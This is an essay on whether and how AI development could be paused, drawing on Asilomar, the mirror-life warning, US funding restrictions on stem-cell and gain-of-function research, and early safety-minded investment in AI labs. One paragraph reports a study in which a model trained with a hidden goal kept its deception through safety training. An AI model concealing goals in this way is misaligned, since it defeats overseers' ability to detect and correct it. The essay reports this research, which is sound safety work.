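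Supporters argue that caution saved time in the end by reassuring the public and preventing a harsher law. Watson was unconvinced and later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations magazine. The threat of legislation was real, but the scientists' own letter had done much to alarm the public. Without the letter, scientists might have avoided regulation for a few more years, or an accident might have led to tougher rules. The historical record doesn't show which would have happened.

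### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, while most of its important sugars are right-handed. A mirror organism would reverse the handedness of both. Nobody has made one, and a bacterium is the most plausible first candidate.

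Immune systems and enzymes depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then infect many kinds of plants and animals and spread with little to keep it in check. Scientists had raised this possibility before. In *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) cited a 1992 letter in *Science* that urged anyone hoping to synthesise such life to consider the consequences before starting. The earlier warnings led to no organised restraint, perhaps because the technology was still distant.

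In December 2024, 38 researchers published a warning in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), their report asked scientists to pause mirror life research and funders to commit to not supporting it. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least ten years away.

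Several authors had previously had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre where some of them work. Kate Adamala, who builds synthetic cells at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course after studying the risks. Her withdrawal matters more than a typical scientist's would because few people have the skills to replace her. *Danger in the mirror*, an article in The Biologist, reports that the authors believed no other group was actively trying to create mirror bacteria.

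Funders' commitments have been less consistent. The Biologist reports that several US funders have confirmed they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, or have said that the synthetic biology they support should avoid making it possible. Others have paid for discussion. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* (2024) grant provided $30,000 for scientists to discuss the threat, and an NIH institute helped fund an October 2025 workshop that Gillum and Daemmrich describe in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*.

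In March 2026, scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, and in July 2026 the US government prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But there is no binding global ban, and many restrictions tied to public funding do not cover privately funded work, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by academics at the National University of Singapore.

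Hardly anyone defends creating a mirror organism. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees. The dispute is over how early the research should stop. Mirror-image molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. Etelcalcetide, for instance, is a drug for dialysis patients made almost entirely from right-handed amino acids. Evans (2025) criticises the warning for giving little guidance on where acceptable research ends. A loose reading would allow all the preparatory work, until making a mirror bacterium became almost trivial, while a strict one could stifle biochemistry, since nearly all of it produces knowledge that might help someone make one.

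Meanwhile, the science needed to make a mirror cell has advanced. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made from non-living components, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, nor alive in the usual sense, but such work shows how to build something more lifelike by adding one kind of component after another. The Straits Times commentary also cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

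The warning has probably had little effect so far on when anyone could make a mirror organism, because that was a distant goal even for those pursuing it. It may have more effect on who tries, because funders and young scientists can choose other work before anyone has built a career or a company on mirror bacteria.

### Why one defector can be enough

Any voluntary halt is vulnerable to what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. Suppose several people can each take an action that would affect everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Even if they all mean well, their estimates will differ. The person with the most favourable estimate is the most likely to act, and also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Adding more people makes the action more likely, even if the newcomers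 are as careful as the rest.

Take 20 independent teams, each with a 5 per cent chance of breaking a moratorium. The chance that any one team complies is 0.95, so the chance that all 20 comply is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one defects is therefore:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent

With five teams, the chance that at least one defects would be 23 per cent, and with 100 it would be more than 99 per cent. To keep that chance to 5 per cent with 20 teams, each team's chance of defecting would have to fall to about one in 390.

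A longer halt is also more likely to be broken. If each team's 5 per cent chance applies to a full year, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one of 20 teams breaks a seven-month moratorium. Over ten years, a breach is almost certain. Berg's moratorium was easier to keep partly because it was short, whereas a norm against mirror life would have to last indefinitely.

The calculation assumes that the teams decide independently, but often they don't. Shared discussion can correct an optimistic mistake, and a common funder can make every team less willing to defect. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give weight to what others in the group think, or defer to a collective decision. The show of hands at Asilomar worked similarly. Watson voted against the outcome but did not claim a right to ignore it.

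A researcher who breaks the halt must also be able to complete the work. Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, and "Confronting risks of mirror life" said that doing so would require large investments and major technical advances. A team that tried would probably need years, during which colleagues or funders might notice. The risk will grow if better tools let a small group do it quickly.

At an international summit in 2015, scientists agreed that it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to produce babies before resolving the safety questions and reaching broad agreement in society. He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, broke this norm. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. He had told a few foreign scientists about his plans, and some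 had advised him against them, but none raised the alarm publicly in time to stop him.

His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues, sentencing one to two years in prison and giving the other a suspended sentence. The authorities banned He from working in assisted reproduction for life, and China later made implanting edited human embryos a specific crime.

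These penalties probably discouraged imitators, but they came after the births, and the trial confirmed that a third edited baby had been born. Punishing researchers after a breach is a reasonable deterrent when each breach affects a few people. It would be much less useful for research on an organism that could reproduce and spread, because one breach might do most of the harm.

### How AI differs

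Berg could invite much of his field's elite to Asilomar, whereas the largest AI conferences attract more than 10,000 people. But only a few companies have enough compute to train the most capable systems, so far fewer could break a pause at the frontier. By the calculation above, a pause among five labs is far easier to hold than one among 100. As methods spread and chips improve, though, more organisations can repeat what the leaders did a few years before, so a pause that starts with five possible defectors may later have more.

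AI research is also funded very differently. NIH could make a scientific norm a condition of employment for thousands of people without waiting for Congress. Frontier labs get their money mainly from investors and customers, who have no common committee and profit if the work continues. The AI company employees who published a joint letter in July 2026 had no comparable funder behind them.

Berg also made his request before much money was at stake. According to the Asilomar statement, the technique had no practical applications yet. Genentech opened a year later, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent engineered organisms. By then, a scientist making Berg's request would have had to persuade shareholders as well as other scientists. AI companies already have products and investors, so in this respect mirror life is closer than AI to recombinant DNA in 1974.

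Violations of a moratorium would be harder to detect in AI than among academic biologists. A biologist who broke the moratorium could get credit only by publishing, while an AI company can profit from a method it keeps secret. Outsiders can see a large data centre but cannot easily tell whether the company is using it to train a more capable system or to serve customers. Smaller experiments that make training more efficient would be even harder to spot. A norm against very large training runs would therefore be easier to check than one against capability research in general, but researchers could still prepare for the next run.

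AI researchers would also struggle to agree on when to relax a halt. Recombinant DNA scientists could test weakened bacteria and see that ordinary experiments were safe, then loosen the rules in stages. Mirror-life researchers could get some of the decisive evidence only by making the organism that the norm forbids. AI falls in between, because researchers can test each system before they build a stronger one, but a safe result may not hold for a much more capable system.

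## When the US government withheld research money: stem cells and dangerous pathogens

NIH could enforce its 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA because it paid for most of the work. In two other fields, the US government has refused to fund certain research while leaving it legal. In 2001 it restricted funding for studies of human embryonic stem cells, and in 2014 it paused funding for experiments that could make some viruses more dangerous. Scientists in either field could continue if they found other funding. How many did, and how long it took them, roughly indicates how much a public funder can affect the pace of research.

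### The stem-cell rule of August 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the human body, so scientists hope to use them to study diseases and repair damaged tissue. But obtaining them destroys an embryo a few days old, which makes them controversial, as Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick (2012) explain in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*. A single embryo can yield a "line", a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory and can be shared among scientists.

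James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cell lines in 1998. He used money from the biotechnology company Geron, because Congress had prohibited federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. The Clinton administration decided that NIH could still fund research on lines created with non-federal money, and NIH invited proposals in August 2000. George W. Bush's administration put those proposals on hold. In August 2001 Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal funding for research on existing lines but not on any created later. The rule did not limit private, state or local funding.

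This allowed more funding than before, since NIH had not yet funded any such work, but less than scientists had hoped for. Bush said more than 60 lines qualified, but only about 20 ever became available. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the eligible lines, which made them less useful for treating patients. In 2005 the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells, out of roughly $550 million for stem cells of all kinds.

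Researchers who wanted to use newer stem cell lines had to keep that work separate from anything their federal grants supported. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said he was limiting his effort in the field. Researchers who used private money had to raise it, then set up another laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies, so each private dollar bought less research.

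### How far American research fell behind

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tried to measure the rule's effect on American research by comparing stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that the rule did not affect. The comparison was needed because American research could have changed for other reasons. Science was already spreading to other countries, and the attacks of 11 September came a month after the announcement. Both fields had begun with American breakthroughs in 1998, scientists thought them about equally important, and few researchers could easily move from one to the other.

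They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, which NIH had listed in a report of June 2001, and 51 on RNA interference from a list by a company that sold supplies for that research. For each year up to 2007, they counted the later papers that cited these and sorted them by whether the main contact author worked in the United States. In simplified form, their calculation was:

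effect = (change in the ratio of US to foreign citations, stem cells) ÷ (the same change, RNA interference)

Here "change" means the ratio after the policy shift divided by the ratio before it. If the ratio halved for stem cells and stayed the same for RNA interference, the effect would be 0.5, or a 50 per cent shortfall. The full regression also adjusts for the age of each original paper, how often scientists cited it in general, and the calendar year.

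American follow-on research was about 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 per cent below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall then shrank to an average of 29 per cent between 2004 and 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The average shortfall was 33 per cent at the 25 leading American research universities and 46 per cent at other institutions. The leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while the others had only partly recovered by 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

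The drop in 2001 came too early for the rule to explain much of it, since a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, and accept that this uncertainty may also have contributed to the later shortfall.

The result also depends on the choice of comparison. When the study compared embryonic stem-cell research with research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, it found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. The study describes this comparison as unsuitable because researchers could switch between types of stem cell. But if Americans had switched to adult and animal cells, the shortfall in embryonic research should have looked larger. Perhaps the rule discouraged American stem-cell research in general, or perhaps the American share was falling partly for other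 reasons.

The study is also better evidence of where the research took place than of how fast the field advanced. Suppose American and foreign laboratories each publish 100 papers a year, and then the work behind 20 of the American papers moves abroad. The United States now publishes 80 papers and other countries publish 120. American output has fallen by a third relative to foreign output, but the world total is still 200.

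### Who replaced the missing money

Private donors responded first. By 2004 Douglas Melton's group at Harvard had created 17 new lines without federal money and offered them to other scientists. The same year Harvard founded a stem-cell institute, which had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Furman and colleagues think private funding roughly equalled federal funding in the years after the rule, though they had no precise figures. Much of the private money went to famous institutions, which helps explain why the leading universities recovered sooner. Even Harvard took a few years to raise the money and set up laboratories that complied with the rule.

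The largest replacement for federal money came from California, but it arrived too late to start the recovery. In November 2004, voters there approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research and created an institute to distribute it. Spread over ten years, that would be $300 million a year, more than 12 times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, though the state money also paid for buildings and other kinds of stem cell. Opponents sued, and the state could not sell the main bonds until 2007. Even the first state research grants, which New Jersey awarded in December 2005, came after American research had begun to catch up. The promise of Californian money may still have persuaded some scientists to stay in the field.

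Other countries provided laboratories as well as money. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden had more permissive rules, and American scientists could leave the restricted part of a project to partners there. But those countries had less to spend, and the Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* reports that most of the world's stem-cell scientists and companies were in the United States. Finding new money for an American laboratory was often easier than moving the research abroad.

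Scientists could also look for cells that raised fewer objections. Adult stem cells were already available, but they cannot turn into every type of cell. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported that adding four genes to ordinary mouse cells made them behave much like embryonic stem cells. The next year, his group and Thomson's did the same with human cells. Yamanaka wanted to avoid using embryos, but the American rule had little to do with his discovery because he was working in Japan.

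*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the rule had increased total funding by mobilising states, industry and philanthropists. That is plausible over the long run, since Californians would hardly have voted for $3 billion if NIH had been funding the research freely. The leading universities got round the rule in about three years, but it lasted seven and a half, until President Obama opened federal funding to research on newer lines in March 2009.

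### The pathogen pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of it is harmless, such as work to make a vaccine strain grow better, but some experiments could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Two bird flu studies in 2011 started an argument over whether such work was worth the risk. In 2014, a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories led the government to pause funding for some of this research, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014).

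In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals, until it adopted a new policy. It also encouraged scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it, as BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported.

The pause covered very few projects. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that NIH had identified 18 that might be covered, and that the number could change after NIH talked with each researcher. At a meeting of the government's biosecurity advisers, NSABB (2014), an official explained that NIH was judging projects case by case and had not meant to include some virus samples. Later press accounts put the total at 21 and reported that NIH exempted 10, five on influenza and five on MERS. Agencies could exempt work they considered urgent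 for public health or national security.

NIH ended the pause in December 2017 (Scharping, 2017, *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*). By then, HHS had set up a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of individual proposals before NIH funded them.

There were too few projects for a statistical comparison like the one for stem cells to show much. Scientists who got no exemption could be delayed for the full three years, because few other funders wanted to support the work. A more dangerous virus has no commercial market, and donors who would pay for a possible diabetes treatment have little reason to pay for this research. NIH also had influence abroad, having helped to fund both of the 2011 studies, including the one that a Dutch laboratory carried out.

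### The 2025 order and its aftermath

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a broader halt. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that it would last until the government had a safer and more enforceable policy, which officials had 120 days to put in place. Scientists who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for five years. Within two days NIH had stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In June it told researchers that it would end support for such research in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest (NIH, 2025).

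By the end of July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, many of them basic studies of the bacterium. An NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Suspending those too would have brought the total to more than ten times the number in 2014. A broad definition stopped more research, including much that few people would have called dangerous.

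The replacement policy came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. A new independent body must review any project that might fall into that category before an agency can fund it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the review body exists and NIH has issued its own requirements, due in mid-November. By October 2026 some scientists had been waiting well over a year.

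The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter rules feared vague wording would leave scientists unsure what they were allowed to do. An unclear rule can deter more research than intended, because a university risks losing all its grants over one disputed experiment.

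### When a public funder has power

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the funder's share. If a government supplies a share s of a field's money and other funders replace a fraction r of what it withdraws, the field loses:

s × (1 − r)

If a government withdraws 80 per cent of a field's funding and other funders replace a quarter of that money, the field loses 60 per cent of its funding. A government that supplies only 2 per cent can remove at most 2 per cent. Other funders also replace more of the money over time, as they did for stem cells, so a restriction that has a large effect in its first two years may have little effect by the fifth.

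How quickly other funders replace withheld government money depends on who else wants the results. Stem cell research might lead to treatments that patients, companies and states were eager to pay for, and new donors could support researchers who already had the skills. The restricted virus experiments had fewer potential backers and needed specialised laboratories, which a scientist could not easily build with a private gift.

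Conditions on grants can affect more research than the calculation suggests. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes any federal life-science money must monitor its privately funded work for dangerous gain-of-function research and report what it finds every year. If it breaks the rules, it can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Few universities would give up all such funding to protect one project. But the policy only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research.

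### Public money and frontier AI

Frontier labs already rely on private money. Private money was available to replace the government's for stem cell research, and for AI it is already much larger than the government's. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on computing and data for academic AI researchers. Microsoft alone spent more than ten times that amount on buildings and equipment in its 2023 financial year. If the government refused to pay for AI research, it would therefore do little to delay a frontier lab's next training run.

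The government would have more power over universities, which depend on it for many things besides AI. In October 2026, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* carried a Pentagon announcement that security audits of 30 universities had led to more than 80 actions to end relationships with foreign organisations, including some not on the government's list. A similar condition on AI research could stop particular projects quickly, but some researchers would move to companies, where it would not apply.

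Cutting public computing would mainly hurt people who cannot afford to rent chips themselves. They include safety researchers, some of whom also rely on government grants, and academics who independently test commercial AI systems. Withdrawing public money across the board could therefore slow safety research more than capability research, which would defeat much of the purpose of delay.

Defence contracts make the government a customer of leading AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is too little to fund frontier development, but losing a contract could also deter other customers. The government has shown little wish to withhold money from AI in general, even when it is used in research on dangerous biology. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country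 or organisation of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that officials chose to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of defunding it.

Public money may matter most for early-stage ideas. A method that no company wants today could depend on small grants, as neural networks once did. But frontier labs now do their own exploratory research and can hire academics as soon as an idea looks useful. Withholding grants could delay an unproven approach by years, but would have much less effect once the approach worked well enough to attract investors.

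## Safety-minded investors and the founding of AI companies

Several of the first people to fund today's frontier labs did so because they feared what the labs might build. They expected AI companies to find funding anyway, and hoped to be a better influence than investors who weren't worried about the risks. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who made his fortune from the sale of Skype, told Semafor that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, 2023). By then he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, and he thought the plan had failed.

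### Who invested and what they got

The rights that came with the money varied a great deal:

| Company and starting year | Early money | Control that came with it | Later money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Tallinn's fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% | Tallinn became a director | Google bought the company in 2014 |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Pledges of $1 billion in 2015; $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 | A board seat for Open Philanthropy | $13 billion from Microsoft, 2019 to 2023 |
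| Anthropic, 2021 | $124 million in 2021, in a round Tallinn led; $580 million in 2022, mostly from FTX | A plan for an independent body to elect directors | $141.1 billion in total by June 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | $1 billion within four months | None made public | $8 billion in total, including $5 billion from Nvidia |

Tallinn's stake in DeepMind was too small to give him much voting power, so any influence he had came from his board seat. He lost both the stake and the seat when Google bought the company.

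OpenAI began as a non-profit. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and others pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later reported receiving only about $130 million in donations. Almost a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation offered general support instead. In return, the foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and took joint charge of overseeing safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from this partnership than from the work its money would fund. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who advised the foundation, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such close ties made the partnership easier to arrange and its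 results harder for the foundation to judge impartially.

The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists the other investors in that round as James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Moskovitz was also Open Philanthropy's main funder. In 2022 most of Anthropic's new funding came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. FTX went bankrupt that November. In 2024 its administrators sold its stake of about 8 per cent for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, to institutional buyers who need not have shared FTX's motives for investing.

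At Safe Superintelligence, the concern about safety came from the founder, Ilya Sutskever. He had been OpenAI's chief scientist and, as a student, had helped create the 2012 image-recognition network. He raised money from ordinary venture investors on unusual terms. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reported, when the company was valued at $32 billion, that he had not promised a breakthrough, a product or revenue. This gives Sutskever time to work on safety without having to sell a product, but outsiders cannot tell what would happen if he changed his mind.

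### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Early investors lose influence even if they never sell, because each new issue of shares reduces their percentage of the company. Suppose an investor owns 10 per cent of a company that then holds six more funding rounds, each selling new shares worth 15 per cent of the enlarged company. The investor ends up with 10 × 0.85^6, or about 3.8 per cent.

Anthropic tried to avoid this by giving some control to people whose power would not depend on how much they had invested. Its 2021 funding documents provided for a committee that would elect directors, and by 2023 this had become the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. Under the original schedule, described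 in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones.

The company is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law allows its directors to weigh the public interest against profit, but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust was supposed to give a majority of the directors a reason to take the public interest seriously, because the trustees could remove them.

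*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. The trust's legal designers did include a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended the failsafe as a precaution, saying that nobody had tried such a structure before and the first attempt might be badly designed.

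Anthropic disclosed more about who controls the company before its stock-market flotation, planned for November 2026. The trust elects three of the seven directors on its own, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Other shareholders elect three more, and the seven founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

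If the trustees wanted to stop a training run they thought was dangerous, they would first have to find out about it. Anthropic must notify them of certain major actions, but a training run may not be one of them. They could not dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They would need to persuade or replace their own three directors, then win over at least one of the other four. The trust could therefore help founders resist commercial pressure, but would have difficulty stopping them if they were determined to go ahead.

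Outside investors are in an even weaker position. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon and Google were due to own a combined 28.4 per cent of Anthropic after the flotation, all in non-voting stock. This keeps Anthropic's largest backers from taking control through their shares. But most of that control belongs to the founders, and the 2021 investors have little of it.

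### What the investors influenced

Open Philanthropy argued that working closely with OpenAI would help it respond to a wide range of situations and was more likely to have the impact it wanted than funding any particular line of research. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that did only safety work. Open Philanthropy planned to review whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did.

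There is little public evidence of such differences. A commenter on the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* recalled that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but thought it very hard to show what his presence changed. During his time on the board, OpenAI created a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. He may have obtained better terms, or the same thing might have happened without him. He left in 2021. When a majority of the board dismissed Altman as chief executive two years later, even they had to reinstate him within days under pressure from staff and investors.

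Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suggested that OpenAI's real gain from Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was the approval of a funder known for its concern about AI risk, which could matter more to a rich start-up than the money. If so, the grant may have helped OpenAI recruit people who would otherwise have been wary of it, though nobody has measured this. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

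Tallinn's experience at Anthropic was mixed. He told Semafor that the company could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns. The company showed restraint, but its founders already held those views and he did not need to impose them. In 2023 he wanted Anthropic to support a six-month pause on the most powerful AI, but it declined to sign the open letter, saying its policy was not to sign petitions. He had also passed up a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

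The case for doing safety research inside a leading lab has better support. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. He wanted to see whether standard safety training would remove the deception. In January 2024 his group reported that it often did not, and that the hidden behaviour persisted most in the largest models they tested. An outside researcher with access only to a finished chatbot could not have done the experiment. But it required only a capable model that the researchers could retrain, not the most capable one in the world, so a company might do much of this work while staying one generation behind its rivals.

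Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its safety standards. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to specified levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but the British government had also asked the leading companies for such policies before an international summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example probably led its rivals to publish months earlier than they otherwise would have. It is harder to know whether the policies made any particular AI system safer.

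### One more competitor

When Tallinn invested, he was pleased that a safety-focused company would exist, but he also saw its creation as "proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the rest. The history of the four companies supports this worry, since people who distrusted an existing lab repeatedly responded by setting up another. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control advanced AI. Dissatisfaction with OpenAI then led to Anthropic, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence.

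Anthropic entered the commercial race after OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022. The general public could not use Claude until July 2023, according to Vox. But Anthropic has since become one of the companies that set the pace. In late 2026 Mowshowitz judged its best model clearly ahead of those its rivals had released, and described its core business plan as using AI to build better AI. Anthropic began as a way to make the frontier safer, but it now has strong commercial reasons to advance it.

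Anthropic also employs about 5,300 people, many of whom could have worked on safety elsewhere or on capabilities at a rival. Safety research loses only those who would have worked on safety elsewhere, and only if they do less for safety at Anthropic than they would have done there. Some safety researchers came to Anthropic from rivals. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and then joined Anthropic.

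Later investors put in far more money than the early ones. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, and planned to invest $10 billion in 2023, which together is more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Also in 2023, Google invested $300 million in Anthropic, well over twice the company's entire first round. The money Anthropic raised in 2021 and 2022 is about 0.5 per cent of what it had raised by June 2026.

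Founding a lab has meanwhile become routine. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research labs, or "neolabs", founded in two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) cites a broader count by the venture firm Leonis Capital, including robotics and scientific AI, of 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024. Both counts average about $790 million per lab, more than Anthropic raised in its first two years. A few very large rounds pull up that average, but investors no longer need a safety-minded backer to go first.

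### What would have happened without the money

Judging the early investments requires knowing whether the companies could have raised the money elsewhere, and how soon. It also requires knowing what the founders would have done instead, whether rivals would have moved more slowly, and how much the extra safety research reduced the danger. Public evidence is scarce on all of these except the availability of other funding.

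Google's investment in early 2023 suggests that commercial money was available to Anthropic within two years. If Tallinn and the others had refused in 2021, the founders might have found a venture firm at once, started smaller or stayed at existing labs. A delay of zero to two years seems plausible. The effect on the frontier in those years would have been much smaller, because OpenAI and Google were developing similar models and the founders could have continued capability research there. The larger effect would have come later, once Anthropic was strong enough to put pressure on its rivals.

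What defenders of Tallinn's investment in Anthropic can claim depends on whether other investors would have funded the company anyway. If they would have, his money did little to speed up AI, but he also gets no credit for the company's safety research, only for terms that other investors would have refused, such as the plan for the trust. If nobody else would have funded it, he helped bring about both the safety research and the extra competition. The evidence for faster progress is somewhat firmer than the evidence for lower risk, because people can see a company's models and revenue but not a disaster it prevented.

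### Selling shares and the cost of capital

People who think AI companies are dangerous can also refuse to own their shares. Divestment is supposed to work by raising a company's cost of capital, the return investors demand before they fund it. Selling existing shares takes no cash from the company, because another investor buys them, but if many people sell, the share price must fall until others are willing to buy. The company then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, so projects with modest expected returns stop being worthwhile.

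Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated the size of this effect. They compared a market in which everyone will hold any share with one in which some investors refuse "dirty" companies. The resulting rise in the dirty companies' cost of capital, relative to that of the others, is approximately:

P × d × w/(1 − w) × (1 − ρ²)

P is the extra return that shares have historically earned over safe assets, about 6 per cent a year. Dirty companies make up a fraction d of the market, and investors who refuse to hold their shares own a fraction w of wealth. The correlation between the returns of dirty and clean shares is ρ.

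The term w/(1 − w) measures how much the remaining investors have to buy. If 2 per cent of investors sell, the other 98 per cent each need to buy only slightly more. The last term measures how much extra risk this adds for them. At the correlation of 0.93 that Berk and van Binsbergen measured, clean shares can match about 86 per cent of the variation in dirty ones, so the buyers need little compensation.

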